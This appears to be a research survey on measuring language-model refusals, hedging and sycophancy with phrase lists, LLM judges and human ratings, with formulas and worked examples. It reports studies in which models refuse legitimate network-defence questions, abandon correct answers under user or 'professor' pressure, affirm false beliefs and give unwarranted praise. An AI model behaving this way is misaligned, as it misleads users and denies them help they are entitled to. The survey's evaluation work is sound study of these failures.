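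Differences in the models' wording probably account for much of the rest. Quan and colleagues applied one list to 32 models from many developers, while Joad and colleagues ran their experiments on three. Röttger and colleagues found that the accuracy of one list can vary greatly between models given the same prompts. People judged that GPT-4 had fully or partly refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions, and phrase matching gave 96%. For a small model from Mistral, people's judgments gave 36% and phrase matching gave 7.5%.

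The accuracy of the count also depends on the prompts. The same list slightly undercounted GPT-4's refusals on XSTest's unsafe questions but overcounted them on the harmless ones, where it gave 13.2% and people counted 8.4%. A long technical request may also give a model more ways to decline indirectly than a one-sentence question does, though neither 2026 study tested this.

The choice of phrases can reverse the direction of the error. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots responded to students who were defending computer networks in a competition. Its list of refusal phrases included "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", which are natural in ordinary security advice. In a sample of 200 replies, the list flagged 50% as refusals, while three human labellers, voting by majority, counted 35%. The list and the labellers agreed on 80% of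 replies, which implies 35 false alarms and 5 misses. Kappa was 0.60, close to the 0.54 in the toxin study, even though this list found far too many refusals and the toxin study's list found far too few.

Campbell and colleagues infer that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. This is doubtful, because the phrase list flagged only 12.2% of their full set of 2,390 conversations, so a sample in which it flagged half can't be typical. If they drew half the sample from flagged replies and half from the rest, about 35% of flagged replies would be false alarms and about 5% of unflagged ones would be missed refusals. Across the full set, the roughly 102 false alarms and 105 misses would nearly cancel out, so the published overall rate could be almost exactly right. But the estimate of misses rests on only five cases, so the published rate could also be several points too low.

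Two other checks gave results closer to the toxin study's than to XSTest's. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested phrase matching on 50 replies and found that it made no false alarms but caught only 36% of refusals. On the 4,400 human-labelled test replies in *SORRY-Bench*, phrase matching agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.37. Five fine-tuned language models exceeded 0.80, and a much smaller one, BERT, reached 0.75. Part of that gap arises because *SORRY-Bench* does not count a reply as a refusal if it apologises or adds a disclaimer but then helps.

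### Fitting the list to the model

A list works better when researchers build it from the replies of the model they are testing. *OR-Bench* ran 10,000 prompts through each model to find its usual ways of refusing. On sampled replies, the resulting lists came within 2.4% of GPT-4's judgments for GPT-3.5 and within 1.2% for Llama 3 70B, though GPT-4's judgments may differ from those of human raters. *OR-Bench* then used phrase matching on its full set of 80,000 prompts, because a language-model judge would have cost too much, and used GPT-4 on the smaller, harder sets. A fitted list may stop working when a new version of the model words its refusals differently.

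Anyone who checks a phrase list by hand should read some of the replies it did not flag. In the toxin study, 53 of the 57 flagged replies were refusals, so a person who read only those would have had little reason to doubt the list. But the list missed 41 refusals among the other 143 replies.

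## Do hedging words show how uncertain a model is?

Counts of hedging words like "perhaps" and "might" are harder to check than counts of refusal phrases, because readers can usually tell whether a model refused but have more trouble telling how uncertain it was.

Linguists call such words hedges. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recount in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" is hedging in this sense, but may have no doubt about what a penguin is. Later lists concentrate on words that weaken a claim. Terranova and colleagues took the hedge terms in Ken Hyland's 1998 book on scientific articles and looked for them in English answers that GPT-5 mini had written at four levels of confidence.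 At least one term appeared in 67.5% of the answers. Some of the remaining answers were meant to sound confident, so they may have contained no hedges.

### Four things a count might measure

Suppose a user asks when Rembrandt finished *The Night Watch*, and a chatbot replies, "It was probably 1642." An evaluator who counts "probably" might want to measure any of four things. The first is how cautious the wording is. The second is how confident the chatbot sounds to a reader, who could take "probably" to mean about 70%. The third is the model's internal confidence, which researchers estimate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or from how often it gives the same answer when asked again. The fourth is whether the answer is correct, which it is here.

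A model's wording, the confidence readers infer from it, the model's internal confidence and its accuracy can all differ. If a model hedges but answers "1642" every time, its internal confidence is close to 100%, although its wording suggests less. A reply is direct evidence only of the wording. Claims about readers' impressions need evidence from readers, claims about internal confidence need the model's probabilities or repeated answers, and claims about accuracy need an answer key.

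### What hedge lists count

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in personal conflicts described on Reddit. To measure how tentative the explanations were, they used 12 hedges: "seem\*", "appear\*", "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". They also counted seven confident words, such as "clearly" and "definitely", which they call boosters. The score is

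net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

A match doesn't count if "not", "never" or another negation is in the three words before it. The researchers considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but read 200 occurrences and found that none expressed uncertainty. A typical one was "Your reaction is reasonable." That check justified leaving these words out, but it doesn't show how often the 12 words they kept express uncertainty.

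Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *CEDAR-GRPO*, a paper on a method for training models to find the best explanation of some evidence. They count uncertainty markers in reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. Their markers include "I think", approximations such as "roughly", and frequency words such as "often". An LLM judge, a language model instructed to find the markers, counts them.

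The longest of the three lists is for medical notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) merged two earlier lists into 536 terms. Three reviewers marked 386 of them as adding uncertainty, 46 as adding certainty and 104 as neutral, with good agreement (kappa 0.72). So the reviewers judged that more than a quarter of the terms on this "hedging" list do not make a statement less certain.

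The choice of which words to count as hedges can double a score. In the passage "You may start now. The tests often pass, and I think the fix could not fail," a list containing only "may" and "could" finds two hedges, while a list that also includes "often" and "I think" finds four.

| Marker | Moral-judgment list | CEDAR-GRPO list | Meaning in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| may | 1 | 1 | Gives permission |
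| often | 0 | 1 | States a frequency |
| I think | 0 | 1 | Softens a claim |
| could | 1 | 1 | Part of "could not fail", which expresses confidence |
| Total | 2 | 4 | |

The passage has 16 words, so the scores are 12.5 and 25 hedges per 100 words. Only "I think" expresses doubt, and the shorter list leaves it out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva would have excluded the passage because they drop texts under 20 words. The total of 4 assumes a literal use of Salimi and colleagues' list, but their judge might not have counted "may", because it gives permission here.

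The negation rule doesn't catch "could not" because "not" comes after the marker. Checking the words after the marker too would fix this, but would also discard the real hedge in "might not work". The rule also cancels "perhaps" in "I do not know, perhaps Tuesday", so a real hedge scores zero.

### How confident a hedge sounds to readers

People differ over how much doubt a phrase expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal to answer. Five crowd workers rated each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. For each intended level, the researchers took the average rating from workers who had followed the instructions carefully, then kept only the ratings close to that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622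 of the 10,000 answers still had at least three ratings.

The filter removed careless ratings, but probably also some from people who simply understood a phrase differently. The remaining ratings therefore overstate how much readers agree. The researchers themselves say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be rated 30% or 70%.

Terranova and colleagues recruited 10 crowd workers for each of seven languages and asked them to rate how confident the AI seemed that its answer was correct, using a percentage range instead of a single number. The average range was 39% to 61% for English answers, 47% to 69% for Italian and 34% to 60% for Japanese. The Japanese answers meant to sound most confident received lower ratings than their equivalents in the other languages. GPT-5 mini had written different phrases in each language, so differences in the strength of the phrases, as well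 as between readers, may have affected the ratings.

Language models can estimate how confident a sentence sounds, though not very precisely. GPT-5's estimates for Tao, Yeh and colleagues' answers were typically off from the average human rating by about 14 points out of 100. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on other ratings from the same survey was typically off by about 7. Both models can use the whole sentence, while a word count gives "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm not at all sure" the same score if its list contains neither phrase.

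For *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, an overlapping team (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested another LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, before using it to score hedging in replies from 80 models. They put 13 phrases, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", into sentences such as "Laura believes it is possible that their boss owns a blue car." The judge's scores generally fell as the phrases became less confident. The 7,800 test sentences were all combinations of just 13 phrases, 30 names and 20 statements. The researchers collected no human ratings, so the test shows that the judge can rank simple phrases, but not that its scores match what people understand by them.

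The judge's instructions for the main study assign a confidence of 0.6 to an example answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", and 0.5 to one that says an event happened in "either the first or second episode". The second answer contains no ordinary hedging word. It expresses uncertainty by naming two possibilities, which a word list could catch only by counting "or".

### Whether hedges reflect internal confidence

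A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case its hedges would be informative to anyone who had learned the model's habits. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

They had each model answer a question, then sampled more answers to the same question. An LLM judge checked whether these contradicted each sentence of the original answer. If two of 10 new answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. The confidence associated with a marker is the average over all the sentences that contain it:

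MIC = (1 / *S*) × Σ conf(*s*)

MIC stands for marker internal confidence, *S* is the number of sentences with the marker, and conf(*s*) is the model's confidence in sentence *s*. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its MIC is 0.7.

Liu and Cohan calculated each marker's MIC for 13 models on 11 datasets, then used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences that contained the marker. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other datasets. So a marker's meaning was fairly stable within one kind of task and less stable across tasks.

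Different markers also had similar values. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's MICs averaged only 8% to 29% of their mean. At the lower figure, a model whose markers average 0.8 would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so its confidence would be about the same whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

The order of the markers looked more stable at first, since most models ranked them similarly from one dataset to the next. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a marker. The table shows how the rank correlation between datasets (1 means an identical order) changed when they removed it.

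| Model | With "no hedge" | Without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was more informative than which hedge it contained. This is a reason to score sentences as hedged or unhedged rather than give each word its own weight. But the researchers had told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence, and had used a language model to find the hedges. The result would probably be weaker for ordinary replies scored with a fixed word list.

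Repeated answers are also an imperfect guide to internal confidence, since a model can repeat an answer out of habit. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of the seven languages. The signals were the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, how often it chose the same option in 10 attempts, the percentage confidence it stated, and the confidence its hedges would convey to readers.

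They judged each signal by its expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

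The option probabilities had the lowest error, followed by repeated answers, hedges and stated percentages. The researchers conclude that internal, verbalised and perceived confidence "do not align". Hedges and stated percentages sometimes implied confidence below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Asking for a hedged answer also raised the average error of the option probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28.

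### Why a hedge's meaning changes

A model's average confidence when it uses a hedging word can change between datasets, even if it follows a fixed rule for using that word. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its confidence is below 0.9. Its average confidence in those answers might be about 0.8 on an easy quiz and about 0.4 on a hard one.

Liu and Cohan's results suggest that something like this happens. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's MIC and the model's accuracy on the dataset was 0.60 or higher, so in those models the same word tended to accompany higher confidence on easier datasets. Liu and Cohan interpret the instability across tasks as models failing to use markers consistently, but the fixed-rule example suggests that some of the instability could come from the questions.

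Models may also start hedging at different confidence levels. Suppose two models have identical confidence on 100 questions, with 40 answers below 0.9 and 10 below 0.5. If one model hedges below 0.9 and the other below 0.5, the first hedges four times as many answers. An evaluator who used the number of hedges to measure uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the first model was much less sure of its answers.

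Prompts can also change how hedges relate to a model's uncertainty. Liu and Cohan tried a prompt that told models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brings hedges closer to what readers would expect, but it made the markers' internal values even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. A prompt that makes a model's hedges more useful to readers can therefore also make the choice of hedge less informative about the model.

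### Whether hedged answers are more often wrong

Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested whether confidently worded answers are more likely to be correct. They gave models difficult factual questions, first without and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure. A model they trained then scored how confident each answer sounded. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones using these scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

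| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Without the instruction, the wording of GPT-5's answers did not indicate whether they were right. The wording of Claude Sonnet 4's answers became a good indicator only after the instruction. All four models answered the same questions, so differences in the dataset can't explain the gaps. The scores also favour hedges somewhat, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. Some of the success may therefore come from models declining questions they would have got wrong, rather than from hedging their answers.

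Tao, Dong and colleagues' study of 80 models found more support for hedges. On a hard multiple-choice test, the judge's hedging scores predicted errors better on average than the models' word probabilities or stated percentages did. This seems to contradict Terranova and colleagues, who found that probabilities did best, but the two studies calculated probabilities differently. Tao, Dong and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the words in a response, including its explanation, which partly measures how predictable the prose is. Terranova and colleagues used only the probability of the chosen option. When they tried open questions and had to average over the words of the answer, the calibration error was slightly worse for probabilities (0.54) than for hedges (0.49).

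High scores in the 80-model study don't always mean that a model hedged well. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered only 25% of the questions correctly, yet its hedging score had an AUROC of 0.76, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.75. Tao, Dong and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score these replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the score was partly detecting badly formed replies.

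### Hedges in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain many phrases such as "maybe" and "but wait", which can look like evidence of careful thought. Salimi and colleagues report that the average number of uncertainty markers in a small model's traces rose from 0.87 to 1.37 after training with their method, but only to 0.92 after training on correct answers alone. They conclude that the model learned to acknowledge uncertainty when weighing explanations.

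The increase in hedging is more interesting because their training did not reward hedging directly. They had considered rewarding it but decided that a model could earn the reward through "excessive hedging" without reasoning any better. However, the score is a total for each trace, not adjusted for length. The training rewarded traces for covering more of the evidence, which may have made them longer, so some of the increase could come from the extra text.

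Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared hedging with a more direct measure of careful reasoning. An LLM judge labelled whether the model checked its conclusion in each reasoning trace, and whether the check was strong enough that it could have changed the verdict. Among three reasoning models, QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but only 14.0% of its traces contained a strong check, compared with 21.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. QwQ-32B was also the most likely to change its verdict when the researchers reworded a dilemma.

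The judge's labels for the strength of a check agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.58), though the gap between 14% and 50% is large. Three models are too few to show that models that hedge more generally check less carefully, but they do show that frequent hedges can accompany shallow reasoning. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model reconsidered its answer therefore has to look for the reconsideration itself.

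### What a hedge count can support

A count can support a claim about wording if the evaluator reads some of the matches and adjusts for length. If a new version of a chatbot uses two hedging words per 100 words where the old one used four on the same prompts, its style has changed. The count doesn't measure whether readers find the new version more confident or whether it is right more often.

Changes of this kind can be very small. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote dilemmas in the third person, the models' net stance rose by 0.082 per 100 words. Their explanations averaged about 91 words, so this amounts to one fewer hedge, or one more booster, in every 13 explanations. The difference in style is real across thousands of texts, but few users would notice it.

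Zhou and colleagues' study of medical notes shows how much adjusting for length can matter. They compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages that clinicians rewrote, the number of hedging terms rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. But the rewritten text was also 43% longer, so the rate barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words. In the sections with at least one hedging term before or after the edit, the rate fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3.

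The researchers also scored whether each edit made the text more or less certain, by adding up the reviewers' labels for the terms it added and removed. More sections moved towards uncertainty (3,440) than towards certainty (2,516). Length affects this score too, because the list has eight times as many uncertain terms as certain ones, so adding text tends to push the score towards uncertainty. The score can also mislead because "or" or "if" appears in eight of the 10 most frequent substitutions, and these words don't always express doubt. For example, a doctor who writes "return if the pain gets worse" is giving an instruction.

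The individual substitutions are better evidence that clinicians softened some claims. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more often than they made any other swap. The reverse change is not among the 10 most common, so it happened at most 19 times. The certainty score would probably miss this shift because it treats all terms that add uncertainty as equally strong.

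## Do praise and agreement phrases show sycophancy?

In 2025, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it kept telling them "You're absolutely right!" One of them, the developer Scott Leibrand, filed a bug report. A summary of it, *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, describes a case in which the user had written only "Yes please", which cannot be right or wrong. Another user built a website to count uses of the phrase (yoavf, 2025, *absolutelyright*).

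The *Claude "Absolutely Right" Counter Script* searches conversation logs for "You're absolutely right" or "You are absolutely right", and separately for "You're right" or "You are right". It would miss "You're absolutely correct" and would count "You are right at the memory limit", which isn't agreement. It uploads each day's totals without the number of replies, so heavier use can be mistaken for more sycophancy.

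Better patterns would fix these errors but still couldn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. In *Conversation #1*, a published log of a Claude Code session, the user reports that some HTML files are empty. Claude answers "You're right!" and says it will check. Its next message begins "You're absolutely right!" and confirms that the newer files contain 0 bytes. Claude used the emphatic phrase to agree with a correct report, apparently after looking at the files. It used the milder phrase before looking, so if either was sycophantic, it was the milder one. The tally site, however, treats plain "right" as less serious and labels it "meh".

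Counting praise and agreement phrases can show a habit of speech. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. Answering "Yes please" with "You're absolutely right!" fits that definition well. They argue that sycophancy needs different evidence, because an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

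### What researchers mean by sycophancy

AI researchers have mostly looked for agreement at the expense of the truth, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces how they have tested for it. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues looked at whether assistants matched users' views, gave way on facts or copied users' mistakes. A later test, SYCON Bench, measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under pressure over several turns of conversation. All of these tests score the model's position on the question, so compliments don't affect the result.

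Compliments matter more under the dictionary definition of sycophancy as flattery. Cheng and colleagues proposed a broader definition in ELEPHANT (2025). They call it social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's positive self-image. As Rehani and colleagues summarise it, this can take five forms:

- validating the user's feelings
- siding with the user in a moral conflict
- hedging instead of giving clear guidance
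- avoiding direct recommendations
- accepting the assumptions in the user's question

A list of compliments misses most forms of sycophancy. Hedging is hard to classify by counting words, since "perhaps you could talk to him" might express real doubt or might spare the user an unwelcome opinion. "Perhaps" would then belong on both a list that measures uncertainty and a list that measures sycophancy.

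The definitions also identify different harms. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred and trusted the validating assistants. Validating advice can cause this harm without containing a false claim, so a test based on false claims could miss it.

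In 2025 Batzner and colleagues reviewed this research and, according to Wu and colleagues, distinguished five ways of measuring sycophancy. They called for closer attention to human perception. If sycophancy depends partly on how readers perceive a reply, researchers can't know whether a score matches what readers notice without asking them.

Some researchers now have a language model judge replies against several separate definitions of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, includes rules for such a judge. It labels "good instinct" as inflated praise if the chatbot volunteers it without being asked for a verdict, and labels a favourable verdict as a reversal under pressure if it appears only after the user objects. The rules also count it as a fault if a model doesn't change its answer after the user offers good new reasons. Whether "you're right" signals sycophancy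 or sound judgment can therefore depend on the strength of the user's objection.

### Whether praise and agreement go together

A praise count could still be useful if models that flatter users also tend to agree with their mistakes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether the two behaviours share a mechanism inside open models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. In one example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5.

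As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for examples with a behaviour and subtracted the average for examples without it:

*w* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it)

Here *h* is the activations for one example, and *w* is a direction that stands for the behaviour. Directions are compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones started out almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers.

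The researchers then added these directions to the activations while the model was writing. Adding the praise direction produced more praise but barely changed how often the model agreed with false claims. Adding the false-agreement direction made the model agree with false claims more often and produced little extra praise. Training that removes a model's compliments could therefore leave its agreement with false claims unchanged.

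The result also weakens the case for measuring sycophancy by counting agreement phrases. A model can use the same words to agree with a true claim as with a false one, because in both cases it repeats the user's answer, even though the activations differ.

The researchers added praise to their examples whether or not the claim was true, so praise and agreement were unrelated by design. Their steering experiments show that the two can vary separately, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Training may well change both together. Wu and colleagues report that when Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and the models affirmed false beliefs more often. A jump in warm or complimentary phrases after an update would be a good reason to test whether the model had also become more agreeable about facts.

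Flattery can also separate a sycophantic model from an ordinary one without showing how sycophantic it is. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy using scores from an LLM judge. Flattery scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the modes, all well above the baseline of 0.14. Scores for giving in to the user were nearly the same in all three, at 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.42 at baseline.

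### When praise is excessive

Praise still matters in its own right. Experts disagree about many supposed signs of sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues found that unwarranted praise was among the signs experts recognised most consistently. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding and sets out to measure such praise.

The same compliment can suit one user and patronise another. In one test, a user presented as a five-year-old solved a simple arithmetic problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Great job working through the problem!" When a user presented as an engineer solved a similar problem, Claude wrote "Great work!" and suggested that an engineer would appreciate the straightforward arithmetic. The researchers considered the first compliment warranted and the second excessive. A word count using a list that contains "great job" and "great work" would not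 distinguish between them.

Their measure, SyPr, compares the praise in a reply with the praise the user deserved. A language model first checks whether each sentence praises the user. If a sentence does, the model labels the praise as directed at the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The observed praise for each target, *P*, is the sum of the intensities for that target.

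Warranted praise, *W*, depends on how far the user exceeded expectations:

*W* = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(*V* − *E*))

*V* is the quality of the user's contribution from 0 to 1, and *E* is the score one would expect from that kind of user. For a maths question, *V* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises with performance but never exceeds α. The excess is whatever praise is left over, and SyPr is a weighted sum of the excess for the three targets:

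excess = max(0, *P* − *W*)

SyPr = Σ λ × excess

The researchers chose α, β₀, β₁ and the weights λ to fit replies that two of them had labelled as containing warranted or excessive praise.

This example uses a single target with a weight of 1 and invented values of α = 2, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 5. A hypothetical chatbot says "Great job!" to four users, and the observed praise is 1 each time.

| User and answer | *V* | *E* | Warranted praise | Excess |
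|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, correct | 1 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Engineer, correct | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Child, wrong | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Engineer, wrong | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect praise detector would give all four replies the same score, because the difference lies entirely in the users and their answers.

The researchers tested the measure on labelled replies they had not used to fit it. They also recruited two experienced American schoolteachers, who received a definition of praise but no training in the method. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling replies with excessive praise from the rest.

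| Measure | Researchers' labels | Teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Social sycophancy measures | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Praise adjusted for the contribution | 0.863 | – |
| Full measure | 0.919 | 0.843 |

When comparing one reply of each kind, ranking by observed praise alone got the order wrong about 15% of the time on the researchers' labels and 24% on the teachers'. The full measure reduced these error rates to 8% and 16%. Most of the improvement on the researchers' labels came from accounting for the user's expected ability, since adjusting only for the quality of the contribution raised AUROC by just 0.012. Average precision, which summarises precision across different cut-offs, rose from 0.31 to 0.57 on the teachers' labels.

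The language model that detected observed praise agreed with human labels about as closely as two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.69 against 0.62). A phrase list would probably do worse, because the model could also recognise praise without stock wording, such as Claude's remark that a therapist's shallow argument was one "most people would not arrive at naturally". Even the model lacked the context needed to judge whether praise was excessive.

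The test made that context unusually important, however, because the researchers paired the same contributions with users of very different abilities. They also knew *V* and *E* because they had built the scenarios, whereas an evaluator working with real conversations would have to estimate both, often from very little information. People also disagree about what is excessive. Kappa was 0.74 between the two researchers, 0.58 between the teachers, and 0.45 on average between a teacher and the researchers.

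### Where a praise count goes wrong

The same study shows that a simple praise rate could be misleading. On questions about maths, chemistry and economics, GPT-5.4 praised the user in at least 55% of replies, counting mild acknowledgments such as "That's correct". Human labellers found excessive praise in 0% to 2.8% of its replies, depending on the subject. Treating any praise as sycophantic would therefore give a precision of about 5% at best. But on moral reasoning, the labellers found excessive praise in 49.6% of replies, so the same rule would be right far more often.

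A count can move in the opposite direction from the sycophancy it is meant to measure. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared replies to a bare statement with replies to the same statement followed by "What do you think?" With the question added, Claude's overall praise rate fell slightly, but the share of its replies with excessive praise rose from 10.0% to 13.9%. Someone looking only at the praise rate would have concluded that the question made Claude slightly less sycophantic.

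Part of the problem is that models adjust their praise too little to match what the user deserves. When the researchers grouped replies by warranted praise, GPT-5.4's average observed praise rose from 0.43 in the lowest group to 1.87 in the highest. They emphasise that warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12. The 8.12 figure means little, because any warranted amount above the observed praise gives the same excess of zero. The excess in the lowest group is more informative.

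Some compliments may be better markers of sycophancy than others. Across the four models, 19.5% to 44.0% of replies mainly praised the user's insight, for example by calling an idea nuanced or profound, and 17.2% to 43.0% did so excessively, so nearly all of this praise was excessive. Praise for getting something done appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%. A word list built around "insightful" and "nuanced" might therefore have much higher precision than one built around "great job", though the researchers did not test this. Their scenarios included many empty statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Real users may more often say something insightful, in which case praise for their insight would be excessive less often.

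Anthropic has also taken merit into account when measuring sycophancy. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise "proportional to the merit of ideas" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People rarely agree on a correct answer on these subjects, so the merit of an idea is especially hard to score.

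### Sycophancy without stock phrases

Vennemeyer and colleagues criticise earlier work by Bharadwaj and colleagues for using "coarse regex methods" to measure praise. A regex, or regular expression, is a search pattern like the ones in the "absolutely right" tally. Such patterns work well for stock compliments, but sycophancy often takes other forms. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj and colleagues studied preference models, which score replies so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. To create test cases, they had a language model rewrite replies to be more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language. Mirroring has no fixed vocabulary, because it reuses whatever words the user has just written.

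A model can also give in without using any words of praise or agreement. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a recommendation from the user or from "a Stanford professor". For questions with a correct answer, the recommended option was always wrong. Their sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the recommendation:

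sycophancy rate = answers matching the recommendation / all answers

Their term "sycophancy token" refers to the option a model chooses under this pressure, not to flattering words. In one version of the test, the models had to state only their choice. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, abandoned 83.9% of its originally correct answers when the professor supposedly favoured a wrong one. A count of praise and agreement phrases in those replies would be zero.

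In another version, three open models reasoned step by step before answering, and their reasoning was compared with and without a recommendation in the prompt. Length and sentence structure barely changed, and sentiment differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in each model. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is not clearly visible in these features, but they compared all the reasoning written under pressure, including cases where the model resisted. When Qwen reasoned first, it adopted the professor's option in only 21% of the cases where it had originally been right and 41% of those where it had been wrong. The other cases would have diluted any distinctive wording in the sycophantic ones.

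*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks only at the sentences that did most to push a small reasoning model towards a user's wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted 1,462 such sentences by type. In 41% the model built a plausible but false argument, in 22% it treated the user's suggestion as settled, and in 18% it expressed uncertainty but chose the wrong answer anyway. Five types account for 94% of the sentences, and none of them involves praise. A false argument about chemistry uses the same vocabulary as a sound one, so a reader has to check the argument to recognise that it is false.

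Phrase lists can still help describe sycophantic text that another method has found. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), an LLM judge decides whether a model's reasoning is sycophantic. A separate analysis examines the wording by comparing each sentence with 57 seed phrases in five categories, using similarity of meaning instead of exact matches.

### Asking readers about the whole conversation

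The Social Sycophancy Scale partly meets Batzner and colleagues' request for more attention to human perception. Readers answer eight items about what they noticed in a conversation. Rehani and colleagues developed the scale with 877 participants in three studies. In the second study, chatbots told to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 out of 5, while those told to challenge the user averaged 2.70.

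The scale's three parts behave differently, which is a reason not to put all warm language on one list. Scores for excitement differed much less between the two kinds of chatbot (3.93 against 3.51) than scores for uncritical agreement did (4.46 against 2.70). "Perfect!", which the tally script's instructions give as an example of a pattern to add, might therefore show little about sycophancy. Readers trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the second and third studies) and more when they seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). A count that included both "what a brilliant question" and "I'm excited to help" would combine phrases that readers react to in opposite ways.

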